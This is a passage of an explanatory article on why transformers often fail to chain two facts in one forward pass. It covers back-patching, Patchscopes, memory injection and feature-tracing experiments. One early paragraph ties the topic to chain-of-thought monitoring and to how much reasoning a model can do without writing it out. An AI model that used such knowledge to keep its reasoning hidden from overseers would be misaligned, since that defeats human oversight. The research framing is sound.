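# Why language models often fail to combine two facts in one forward pass, and whether self-report meets the same limit

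## How information moves through a transformer in one pass

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed series of processing stages, called layers, before choosing the next token. One complete run from the input to that choice is called a forward pass. A model that has to answer a question immediately has a single forward pass to choose the first token of its answer.

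For simple facts one pass is usually enough. A model can name John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as John Lennon's spouse. But when asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the same model may well fail unless it can first write down Lennon's name. One explanation is that the name "John Lennon" may emerge so late in the pass that the layers able to use it have already run. Self-report, meaning a model's statements about its own states or behaviour, may face a similar limit. A model may first have to form an internal state and then find the word for it, and without written reasoning both steps must fit into one pass.

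Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that overseers can catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out, partly because long reasoning has to pass through that text. How widely this argument applies depends on how much a model can work out without writing anything.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The model first splits its input into tokens and turns each one into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Every position in the text then carries its own vector up through the layers. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Write h(i, ℓ) for the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ, with h(i, 0) for the vector that enters at the bottom. In the standard description, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, each layer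 adds two terms to what arrives from below:

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

The added term a comes from attention, and m comes from a feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). After the top layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from those probabilities.

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights only to the hidden states there and at earlier positions, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current hidden state. The MLP processes each position separately.

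Much factual recall takes place in the MLPs. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives the idealised example of a sentence about Michael Jordan that should end in "basketball". Attention carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The MLPs at that position combine the two names into a representation of one person and add what the model has learned about him. Attention then carries the result to the end of the sentence so far, where the model predicts the next word.

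Geva and colleagues studied how two older models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), recall facts by blocking parts of the computation on about 1,200 factual queries for each model. Early MLPs added attributes of the subject at the last token of its name. At layer 40 of GPT-2, for example, the position of "Iron Man" held traces of "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Information about the relation being queried, such as who owns the subject or where it is, moved to the last position in the prompt, and attention in the upper layers then retrieved the matching attribute. When the researchers cut the attention links from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. The roles of MLPs and attention vary by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), for example, reports that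 blocking the early attention layers in Qwen models also damages recall substantially.

### The one-way rule

Attention in each layer uses hidden states from the layer just below, and the MLP then uses what attention has added. No layer can use results from the layers above it, so a result that forms at layer n is available only to higher layers, at the same position or a later one. To make the result available to lower layers, the model has to emit a token, which enters at the bottom layer in the next pass.

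Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write the two routes roughly like this:

- attention: h(i, ℓ) → h(j, ℓ+1), for any position j at or after i
- emitted token: h(i, L) → next token → h(i+1, 0), where L is the top layer

The second route carries very little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, one token carries at most about 17 bits. A hidden state in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, takes up 5,120 bytes, or about 41,000 bits. Raw storage is a crude measure of content, but the gap is large enough that most of what a deep layer has computed cannot return to the lower layers in a single token.

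*Turbo Connection* (2026) points out that a token's lower layers cannot use the output of its own higher layers, because the higher layers need the lower layers' output first. Between positions, the restriction is a design choice. When a model starts generating a new token, the higher-layer hidden states of earlier tokens already exist, but Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) observed in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* that the standard transformer does not let the new token's lower layers use them. This restriction allows training to process all the positions of a text in parallel.

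Fan and colleagues also measured how much the restriction hurts performance. They trained small networks to follow programs of 100 simple statements that set, raise, lower and compare three variables. A standard transformer with four layers got 33.7% right, and doubling the layers raised this only to 47.4%. A modified network, in which every layer could use a memory of all the layers at earlier positions, got 99.1%. They explain that under the restriction, each time a statement changes a variable, the new value appears one layer higher, so after enough changes the network runs out of layers.

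A longer prompt does not give the network more sequential steps. Extra tokens add positions that it processes in parallel, but each passes through the same number of layers. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe this in terms of circuits, where more input widens the computation and only an emitted token deepens it. The formal results on depth also start from this distinction.

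### Why stored keys and values are no exception

To avoid repeating work, the software that runs a model stores two vectors for every earlier token at every layer, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much weight attention gives to that token, and the value is what the token contributes. When the model starts on a new token, its memory already holds material from the deepest layers of all the previous ones, but the new token's lower layers can't use it.

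Each layer caches its own keys and values, so an early layer can't read what a later layer computed at previous tokens. Hugging Face's *Caching*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that attention and caching both run independently in each layer. At a new token, layer 3 retrieves the keys and values of layer 3, which come from the hidden states that entered layer 3 at earlier tokens. The output of layer 7 at an earlier token therefore first becomes available to the new token at layer 8, just as it would if the model processed the whole text again. The new token also leaves the earlier hidden states unchanged.

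In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the keys and values a transformer stores add any information. Keys and values are fixed projections of the hidden states, so deleting the stored copies and recomputing everything should not change the output. In six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, the 30 tokens generated were identical with and without the stored copies. Storing keys and values saves time, but it adds no information and does not let later layers pass information back to earlier ones.

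### The two-hop question

The "Imagine" question chains two facts. In the notation of Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, a fact is a triplet of an entity, a relation and a second entity, and a two-hop question joins two triplets that share an entity:

- (e1, r1, e2): (Imagine, performer, John Lennon)
- (e2, r2, e3): (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono)

A hop is a lookup that takes an entity and a relation and returns another entity. The question contains the source entity e1 and both relations, and its answer is the target entity e3. The bridge entity e2, which is the answer to the first hop and the input to the second, is not in the question.

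A model can get from e1 to e3 by writing the bridge down. It might state that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and then that his spouse is Yoko Ono. This is called chain of thought, and the model can use the intermediate steps as input because they appear as tokens. In latent reasoning, the model answers "Yoko Ono" straight away but still uses Lennon as an intermediate step, which exists only in its hidden states.

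A model can give a correct immediate answer without any latent reasoning. "Imagine" and Yoko Ono appear together in many texts, so a model may have learned a direct association between them. A route to the right answer that skips the bridge entity is called a shortcut. Biran and colleagues screened for two kinds of shortcut by removing parts of the question. If a model still outputs "Yoko Ono" when the prompt is "The spouse of the performer is", it is probably guessing a famous name. If it does so after "The spouse of Imagine is", the link between source and target is enough to produce the answer. Depending on the model, the two checks removed between 10% and 14% of the 82,020 questions.

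A model may still have memorised the answer to the complete question from a page that contained it, which neither check would detect. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) raise this objection to tests on real-world facts in general, which is why they teach models invented facts instead.

### An example with twelve layers

Suppose a 12-layer model is given the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and identifies the performer (the first hop) at layer 7. The hidden state at the position of "Imagine" represents John Lennon only from layer 7 onward.

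Suppose also that the MLP of layer 9 stores the fact about Lennon's spouse. Attention in layer 8 can copy "John Lennon" from the position of "Imagine" to the last position, "is", where the model has to produce the answer. The layer 9 MLP then receives Lennon along with the request for a spouse and adds Yoko Ono, which completes the second hop. Three layers remain to turn that into an output.

If the fact about Lennon's spouse is instead stored only in layer 5, the model can't use it here. When layer 5 runs at the position of "Imagine", the hidden state contains the song title but not the performer, so there is nobody whose spouse the layer could look up. Lennon appears two layers later, and the pass then continues to layer 8 without returning to layer 5. The last position has the same problem, because its layer 5 draws on the output of layer 4, where Lennon is also absent. Adding more words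 to the prompt would only add positions with the same problem. The model can still complete "The spouse of John Lennon is", because Lennon is in that prompt from the start and reaches layer 5 in time. It has both facts but can't combine them within a single pass. Balesni and colleagues make the same argument with the first fact in the 20th layer and the second in the 10th, and the title *Hopping Too Late* refers to this kind of failure.

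The difficulty disappears if the model can write before it answers. In the first pass, layer 7 produces a representation of Lennon, and layers 8 to 12 convert it into the output "Lennon". That name is part of the input to the next pass, so layer 5 can now use it, and the model outputs "Yoko Ono". (A name may take several tokens, and so several passes, but that changes nothing important.) Tokens carry little information between passes, but that does no harm here because a name is enough to identify the person.

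This example depends on the second fact being stored nowhere else. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) traced 2,000 facts in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). Typically, the entity had to pass through several layers before the attribute was available, which happened on average by about layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen. For roughly 80% of the facts, a second set of layers could also retrieve the attribute, finishing on average around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. The model might therefore still be able to retrieve the second fact when the bridge entity arrives late. However, the researchers found these later routes by interfering with the computation, and they say it is unclear whether an undisturbed model ever uses them.

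### Decoding and patching

The toy model stipulates the layer at which each entity appears, but in a real model researchers have to find it. Decoding a hidden state means reading out what it encodes. One way is to apply the model's final conversion into token probabilities to a middle layer. Another, used by Biran and colleagues, is to insert the hidden state into a second prompt that leads the model to describe it in words. Patching a hidden state means replacing it with another one during a forward pass and letting the remaining layers run, which shows whether the output depends on it. Decoding alone can't show this, because "John Lennon" may be readable at layer 7 even if no later layer uses that information.

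## Where each hop is resolved, and what back-patching shows

The late-resolution explanation comes from Biran and colleagues, who investigated at which layer and position a model completes each hop, and whether this differs between questions it gets right and wrong. They studied six open models: LLaMA 2 7B and 13B, LLaMA 3 8B and 70B, and Pythia 6.9B and 12B (sizes in billions of parameters). The 70B model has 80 layers and the others have between 32 and 40.

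### Questions a model should be able to answer

The 82,020 questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The researchers sampled entities with many Wikidata statements to serve as bridges. For each bridge, they found one fact that leads to it and another that starts from it, then used hand-written templates to turn the pair into a phrase such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". After they removed questions likely to allow shortcuts, between 70,334 and 74,056 remained for each model.

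The researchers then formed two groups of cases for each model. In the successes, the model completes the two-hop phrase correctly and can also name the bridge when the prompt asks only for that. In the failures, it gets both single facts right but the combination wrong. Since the model knows both facts, these failures must come from how it combines them. To keep any one type of bridge entity from dominating, the researchers took at most 100 successes and 50 failures per type. This left 172 to 656 successes and 202 to 595 failures per model.

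### Turning a hidden state into words

To see where the bridge appears, they used Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues introduced in *Patchscopes* (2024). It makes the model describe one of its own hidden states:

1. Run the model on the question and record the hidden state at one position and one layer.
2. Start a second run on a different prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung) and ends in a placeholder, "x".
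3. At some layer of the second run, replace the hidden state of "x" with the recorded one.
4. Let the remaining layers run and generate text. If the text is about John Lennon, conclude that the recorded state encodes John Lennon.

Biran and colleagues inserted each recorded state at every layer of the second run and generated three texts each time. They counted the bridge as present if any of these texts was about it.

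The method can show how a model resolves a name over several layers. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave Vicuna 13B the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" and decoded the last token's hidden states, those from layers 1 to 3 produced descriptions of a country. Layers 4 and 5 produced descriptions of a royal title, and layer 6 produced a description of Diana herself.

They also point out that the layers of the second run can add information that the recorded state did not contain. In a two-hop question, a state that represents only the song "Imagine" might lead to the description "a song by John Lennon" because the second run supplied the name. Counting only texts about the bridge guards against this, but only to the extent that the matching is strict.

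Chance matches are another source of error. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure on different questions and found that states from shallow layers can produce near-random text. Such text often mentions common entities, such as countries, which may match the bridge by chance. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at layer 4.6 on average, but at 6.3 when they kept only the 10% of texts most similar to the question. Biran and colleagues report 8.9 for the same model on the questions it got right. The layer numbers therefore depend a good deal on the questions and the scoring, so comparisons within one setup are safer than comparisons between setups.

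### Three stages

The two positions that matter most in the "Imagine" prompt are the end of the first-hop phrase (the token "Imagine") and the last position ("is"). Biran and colleagues found a rough sequence on the questions that models answered correctly.

The bridge could be decoded at the end of the first-hop phrase in 46% to 75% of the questions the model answered correctly, depending on the model. On average, it first appeared between layers 5 and 9 in the five smaller models and at layer 27 in the 80-layer model.

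**Information moves to the last position in the middle layers.** The researchers detected this partly with attention knockout, which prevents one position from attending to another in chosen layers. They blocked "is" from attending to "Imagine" in windows of seven layers. If the model then lost the right answer, those layers had been carrying information the answer depended on. They also checked whether Patchscopes could decode the bridge at the last position, and whether an attention or MLP update there pointed most strongly to the bridge. At least one of these three signs was present in 78% to 97% of successes. The earliest sign appeared on average between layers 10 and 16 in the smaller models and at layer 29 in the largest.

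Patchscopes found the target at the last position in 71% to 86% of successes, on average between layers 13 and 17 in the smaller models and at about layer 31 in the largest. In higher layers, the models then raised the probability of the word they output, mostly through their MLPs.

Biran and colleagues place the second hop in the middle-to-upper layers, but on average the target first appears 38% to 51% of the way up. That leaves about half of the network, so the models are unlikely to be running out of layers in a typical two-hop question. The averages can't show that the first hop comes before the second in every question. Liu and colleagues found the target decodable before the bridge in 37% of the two-hop cases they could check in LLaMA 3 8B.

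The timing in LLaMA 3 8B also fits the early and late retrieval routes that Hochman and colleagues found in the closely related LLaMA 3.1 8B. Even in questions the model answers correctly, the bridge appears at layer 9, which is too late for the early route because that route finishes by about layer 5. Correct answers presumably rely on the late route.

### Is the bridge late when the answer is wrong?

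If late resolution causes the failures, the bridge should appear at later layers for questions that models get wrong. The table gives the average layers at which Biran and colleagues first decoded the bridge at the end of the first-hop phrase and first detected information moving to the last position.

| Model (layers) | Bridge appears: correct | Bridge appears: failed | Transfer: correct | Transfer: failed |
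|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 8.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 15.5 | 17.0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 11.2 | 9.3 |

The bridge appears later in the failures of four models, but only LLaMA 3 8B shows a large difference. In LLaMA 2 7B the delay is 0.2 layers, which is too small to mean much, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge appears slightly earlier in failures than in successes. Liu and colleagues' filtering moved the average by 1.7 layers within one model, and only LLaMA 3 8B and 70B show a larger delay.

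These averages also leave out every question for which Patchscopes never found the bridge, and those questions make up between a fifth and three-fifths of the failures. In some of them, the model may not have identified the bridge at all, which is a different problem from identifying it late. The two groups also contain different questions, so part of any difference between them may come from the entities involved.

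The transfer columns are more consistent, with information starting to move to the last position earlier in failures than in successes in five of the six models. In LLaMA 2 7B and both LLaMA 3 models, the average transfer comes before the bridge appears in failures and after it in successes. This suggests a different version of the timing problem, in which information moves to the last position before the bridge is ready.

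The comparison is weaker than it looks, however, because the researchers had to use different criteria for the two groups. A knockout counted for a success only if the model lost the right answer, but failures had no right answer to lose, so any change in the generated text counted. This looser criterion alone could make the first detection come earlier for failures. The knockout also can't show whether the information moving to the last position is the bridge or the song title.

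Another difficulty is that Patchscopes could decode the correct answer at the last position in 33% to 65% of failures. In some of these cases, the decoding run may have supplied the answer itself, since a description of John Lennon could easily mention Yoko Ono. But if the rest are genuine, the model completed the second hop and still output a competing answer.

### Running some layers twice

Because decoding could not settle the matter, Biran and colleagues intervened directly. If the second hop fails because the early layers never see the bridge, giving those layers a later hidden state should help. They call this back-patching:

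1. Run the model on the question and record the hidden state at one position after a later layer.
2. Run the same question again, and at an earlier layer replace the hidden state at the same position with the recorded one.
3. Let the pass continue from there and see what the model answers.

In the 12-layer example, the representation of Lennon appears at layer 7, but the fact about his spouse is stored in layer 5. Copying the state of "Imagine" from layer 7 into layer 4 makes that representation available to layer 5, where the model can look up his spouse. The procedure adds no parameters or text, and the person running it doesn't need to know the bridge entity.

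The researchers tried this at both positions. The table shows how many of the failures they repaired and how many pairs of a later and an earlier layer each model has.

| Model | Possible layer pairs | Repaired at end of first-hop phrase | Repaired at last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
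| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63% | 62% |

For a third to two-thirds of the failures, some rearrangement of the model's own hidden states produces the right answer in one additional pass. In these cases, the model contained enough information to answer without writing out intermediate steps, as the late-resolution hypothesis predicts.

But a repair counted as successful if at least one pair of layers led to the right answer. Someone who didn't already know the answer would see hundreds of outputs per question, many of them wrong, with no way to pick the right one. Biran and colleagues therefore present back-patching as a method of analysis, and expect chain of thought to work far better as a practical way to improve answers. They also report that back-patching kept 100% of the correct answers correct, but by the same criterion this means only that at least one pair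 of layers left each of those answers correct.

With so many attempts, some repairs could be accidents. Suppose each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the right answer merely by disturbing the model. Over 496 attempts, at least one would succeed for 39% of the questions. Real attempts are not independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar states, so a 1 in 1,000 chance would repair fewer than 39%. But many questions have only a few plausible answers. If a model wrongly answers "France" to a question about a country, a small disturbance may well change its answer to the right country.

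Some evidence counts against pure luck. The repair rate does not simply rise with the number of attempts, since Pythia 6.9B, with 496 layer pairs, has a higher rate than LLaMA 3 70B, with 3,160. The successful pairs also form a pattern. In LLaMA 2 13B, repairs at the last position mostly copied a state from the upper layers into the lower ones, and copying into high layers at the end of the first-hop phrase never worked. This pattern is consistent with the model needing more layers to finish. But a random disturbance would also change the answer more often in an early layer, because more layers would follow it.

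The pattern at the end of the first-hop phrase also differs a little from the 12-layer example. In LLaMA 2 13B, the copied states that helped came mostly from low layers, where the model is still working out the first hop. Biran and colleagues suggest that the repetition gives the model a better chance to find the bridge. If so, many of these repairs help the model with the first hop itself, rather than giving the second hop access to a bridge already found in a high layer.

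### Extra depth or many attempts?

A simple control would be to copy states forward, from an earlier layer into a later one. This gives the same number of layer pairs and uses the same kind of hidden state, but it removes layers from the computation, whereas back-patching adds them. If forward copying repaired nearly as many failures, the repairs would have little to do with depth. A second control could insert random vectors of the same length at the same places and count how often at least one of them yields the right answer. A third could choose one pair of layers using half of the questions and test it on the other half, which would remove the advantage of knowing the answers.

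Biran and colleagues report no such comparison. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) gives an example of one, using a model that runs the same layers several times. The researchers gave the model chains of ten hops. Partway through, they replaced the part of the hidden state that encodes the entity reached so far with the same part from a different question. The model's final answer followed the inserted entity more often than it followed random patches of the same size and strength. The two questions always had different answers, so the researchers could tell whether the model moved to a specific answer or just changed its answer. The result comes from a single trained model.

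Even with such a control, a repair could work in more than one way. A state copied from the upper layers at the last position may already contain the target. Copying it down would then give a correct but weak answer more layers to strengthen, and the model would not need to look up Lennon's spouse again. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026), also on looped models, separates retrieval that depends on the bridge from plain copying of the answer. Nobody has done this for the repairs in the six models above. The distinction matters most for the LLaMA models, where back-patching worked better at the last position than at the end of the first-hop phrase.

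Liu and colleagues interpret the repairs differently. They think models often recall possible answers directly from the context in shallow layers, without first finding the bridge. Copying a deep state into a shallow layer would then make the model more likely to recall the right answer this way. They did not test this interpretation with back-patching experiments of their own, but it predicts the same repairs as the late-resolution hypothesis, so repairs alone can't show which is right.

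### Back-patching when the first hop is an image

The closest later tests come from models that accept images. To say which country a pictured glacier is in, such a model also has to make two hops, first recognising the glacier and then recalling where it is. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 of these models on the same questions with the entity shown in a picture and with its name written out. Where possible, they used the original text-only model for the written version. They counted only questions for which the model had identified the picture correctly, and 11 of the 14 still recalled fewer facts from pictures than from names.

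The evidence for a late first hop is clearer with pictures than with text. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify the pictured entity from the hidden states at each layer. In three LLaVA-family models, which lost a lot of accuracy with pictures, the classifiers did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply only in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which lost little or no accuracy, they did well from the early layers on. These models also differ in their training, so the comparison can't prove that the delay causes the loss.

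The researchers also tried to repair 100 failures in each of the three LLaVA models. Unlike Biran and colleagues, they fixed the layers in advance. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, they copied the outputs of layers 6 to 16 into layers 1 to 11 at all the image positions. Back-patching repaired 13% of the failures on average. For comparison, they inserted into the image model the outputs of early MLPs from the text-only model, which had been given the entity's name. This repaired 35% of the failures at positions they selected and 16% at random positions.

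The 35% supports the idea that the image models lack what the early MLPs would contribute. Back-patching's 13% was no better than the result of inserting useful material in a random place, and it was far below the 32% to 66% that Biran and colleagues reported. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but we would expect a large drop if many of the original repairs came from the freedom to choose a different pair for every question.

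In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested many pairs of layers in three image models on five tasks, such as counting objects and recalling facts. For each combination of model and task, they selected the pair that worked best and used it for every question. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap between the picture and text versions of the tasks. For factual recall, the task closest to two-hop questions, the gains were only 0.3, 1.8 and 2.4 points.

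To check whether running some layers twice helps in general, they also applied back-patching to the text versions of the same tasks. The gain was smaller than on the image versions in about 79% of cases, which suggests that image states benefit from early access to later layers in a way that text states do not. But the models were already more accurate on the text versions, so part of the difference may be due to having less room to improve.

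A model can also learn to use such a backward connection. In *Back Attention* (2025), a first pass computes the hidden states of all layers, an extra attention step lets a low layer read from the higher ones, and the model then runs again with the result added to its input. The connection is trained before the test, so nobody needs to know the correct answer to choose layers. According to *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, this improves multi-hop answers. This result is better evidence that feeding later results back to earlier layers helps, although the modified model has additional parameters and is not the original model whose failures needed explaining.

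### Supplying the bridge directly

Before back-patching, researchers had tried a more direct repair, which was to insert the bridge themselves. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, worked with two versions of GPT-2, one with 12 layers and one with 36. One prompt left the model to name the country off whose coast the world's largest coral reef system lies. The researchers took the words "The Great Barrier Reef", converted them into a vector b using the model's own output vocabulary, and added it to the attention output at one layer:

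a(ℓ) → a(ℓ) + τb

Here τ sets the strength of the injection. In this example the probability of "Australia" rose by 189%. With the best layer and strength for each model and dataset, the average increase was between 45% and 424%. The content of the injection mattered, because injecting random common words at the same layer and strength had much smaller effects and usually lowered the probability of the right answer.

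The largest figure is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from the smaller GPT-2 on 1,000 automatically generated prompts, where the right answer started with an average probability of less than 0.1%. The model did no better on the matching single-hop prompts, so it could hardly produce the individual facts it was supposed to combine. On the researchers' 106 handwritten prompts, which the models handled better, the increases were 45% and 68%.

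Injecting a name can also make related words more likely whatever the question is. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested memory injection on LLaMA 2 7B. It raised the probability of the right answer by 221% on the intended questions, and raised the probability of the same answer by 2,672% on unrelated questions, where it started very low. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a loose association between the bridge and the target. For example, adding Lennon's name might make "Yoko Ono" more likely in any context.

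Ghandeharioun and colleagues instead took the bridge from the model's own hidden states. For "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", they ran the part about the company on its own, recorded the hidden state of its last token, and inserted that state at the end of a second prompt, "The current CEO of". Vicuna 13B knew both single facts for only 46 of the 1,104 generated questions. It answered 20% of these 46 correctly when asked directly, 36% when told to think step by step, and 50% with the patch. Here too, a patch counted as successful if it worked for any combination of layers, so the comparison with step-by-step reasoning favours the patch. The researchers also had to know where in the question the first hop ends, and they present the result as a proof of concept.

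Li and colleagues then tested whether models use the bridge. In LLaMA 2 7B and a smaller model, they removed the component of the last position's hidden state that points towards the bridge's name. In layers 15 to 20 this made the right answer less likely, while doing the same for randomly chosen words had almost no effect. So on these questions the bridge contributes at least partly to the answer and is not just a decodable by-product.

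They then made a lasting repair by changing weights. They edited one attention block so that a two-hop question would produce the output of the matching second-hop question, which names the bridge. In one example, the model had given "France" as the country of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective created by the American writer Edgar Allan Poe. After the edit, it gave the United States. It also corrected its answer about the city where Dupin's creator died from Paris to Baltimore, though it had not been edited for that question. Across the edited questions in LLaMA 2 7B, the share in which the right answer was more probable than the original wrong one rose from 59.5% to 87.5%.

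This edit adds no layers to the model. The most influential attention blocks were in layers 18 and 19, more than halfway up, and the layers above them could still reach the answer once they received the right input. The copied output came from a question about Poe's country, so the answer "Baltimore" can't be explained by the target already being in that output. In such cases the upper layers seem able to complete a second hop, and the problem lies in the input they receive. In other cases the copied output may already have contained the target, which would make the original question easy.

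Li and colleagues also sorted the errors LLaMA 2 7B made on 200 two-hop questions. In the largest category (36%), the model stopped at the bridge. Asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN is a citizen, it answered "France". In 15% the bridge seemed to get lost, and in 12% the model took a shortcut to a wrong answer. Another 14% were near misses, such as naming Los Angeles or New York when the question asked for a capital city. Only this last category is illustrated with a bridge that appears too late, at the final layer. The researchers sorted errors by the answers given and show hidden states only for single examples, so the 14% doesn't measure how often a late bridge caused the error. The categories do show that a model can fail in several ways when it knows both facts, and that a late bridge is not the obvious explanation for most of these failures.

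The second lookup can fail even when the bridge is resolved early enough, if the bridge's representation differs from the one that lookup has learned to use. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the researchers took two-hop questions that a model had trained on and replaced the bridge's hidden state at layer 5 with a state for the same entity from a single-hop prompt. Early in training, the swap often made the model answer incorrectly. Later, the model answered correctly after the swap more and more often, first with facts from inside the training distribution and then with facts from outside it. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model did depend on that position. The researchers conclude that a model learns to combine new facts as its representations of an entity become more alike across contexts. Adding layers would not by itself correct a mismatch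 between those representations.

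## Whether models work through the hops in order

A late bridge entity can cause a failure only if the model needs the bridge to find the answer. The 12-layer example takes this for granted: the model looks up Lennon, then looks up his spouse. Liu and colleagues call this view the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis. Each hop has its own group of layers, and the entity that one group produces is the input to the next:

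e1 → lower layers apply r1 → e2 → higher layers apply r2 → e3

A rival view is that the model recalls many related entities in parallel, and later layers select one. "Imagine", "performer" and "spouse" might each make "Yoko Ono" a little more likely, so the model could reach the answer without first identifying Lennon. Identifying this bridge entity late would then do less harm, and failures would need a different explanation, such as weak recall of the answer.

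### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known example of hop-by-hop computation. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The bridge is Texas, and the answer is Austin.

Single neurons in a language model usually respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, built from 30 million units called features. Few features are active on any one input, and many features match a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the output, dropped the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the causal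 influences on one answer.

In this graph, the Dallas features activate Texas features. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that promote naming some capital. The two paths meet in features that promote the output "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features represented California. When they swapped these in for the Texas features in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

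The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin that skip Texas, so the model uses a shortcut and a two-step route in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes of some kind in almost every prompt they investigated.

These experiments don't clearly show how much each route contributes. To suppress a feature, the researchers pushed it to a negative multiple of its usual value, which is a stronger intervention than removing it. The answer "Sacramento" shows that the two-step route can override the shortcut, but the shortcut might still have been enough to produce "Austin" in an undisturbed run. The researchers also chose their published examples from the cases where the method gave them a satisfying explanation, which were only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

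### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested a larger set of questions on newer Claude models. They used the Jacobian lens, which improves on the logit lens. The logit lens takes the model's last step, which converts activations into token probabilities, and applies it directly to a middle layer. It works poorly in lower layers, where the model encodes concepts differently than it encodes its output.

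To correct for this, the researchers measured how a very small change to a hidden state at layer ℓ would change the top-layer hidden states at the same position and at later ones. They averaged the effects over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(j, L) / ∂h(i, ℓ), over prompts and positions j ≥ i

J(ℓ) is a Jacobian, a matrix of rates of change. Multiplying a hidden state by it estimates what that state would contribute to the top layer in an average context. The model's own final step then converts the estimate into a ranking of all the tokens in the vocabulary. If "spider" ranks first, the hidden state tends to make the model say "spider" at some point, even if the model never does so in this particular text.

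The averaging helps separate the bridge from the answer. If a question asks how many legs a spider has, a state that encodes "spider" pushes the model towards "8", so a matrix computed on that prompt alone would mix "spider" with "8". Few of the 1,000 prompts are likely to be about legs, so the push towards "spider" itself should dominate the average. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed the lens as a linear estimate of a state's effect on expected future outputs. They used this analysis to modify the lens, which made it much better at reading out the correct intermediate concepts.

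An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that on questions with an unspoken step, it tends to skip that step and show the answer. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, explains why in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited him to write. A method that learns from correlations also picks up what the model usually goes on to compute from a state, so it can show a conclusion the model has not reached yet. A very small change to the state sets off little of this further processing.

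### Swapping the spider for an ant

Claude completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers.

To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "ant". The lens assigns each token a direction in the space of hidden states. Let V hold the directions for "spider" and "ant", let c be the amounts of the two in a hidden state h, and let c′ be the same amounts exchanged. The intervention is then:

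h → h + V(c′ − c)

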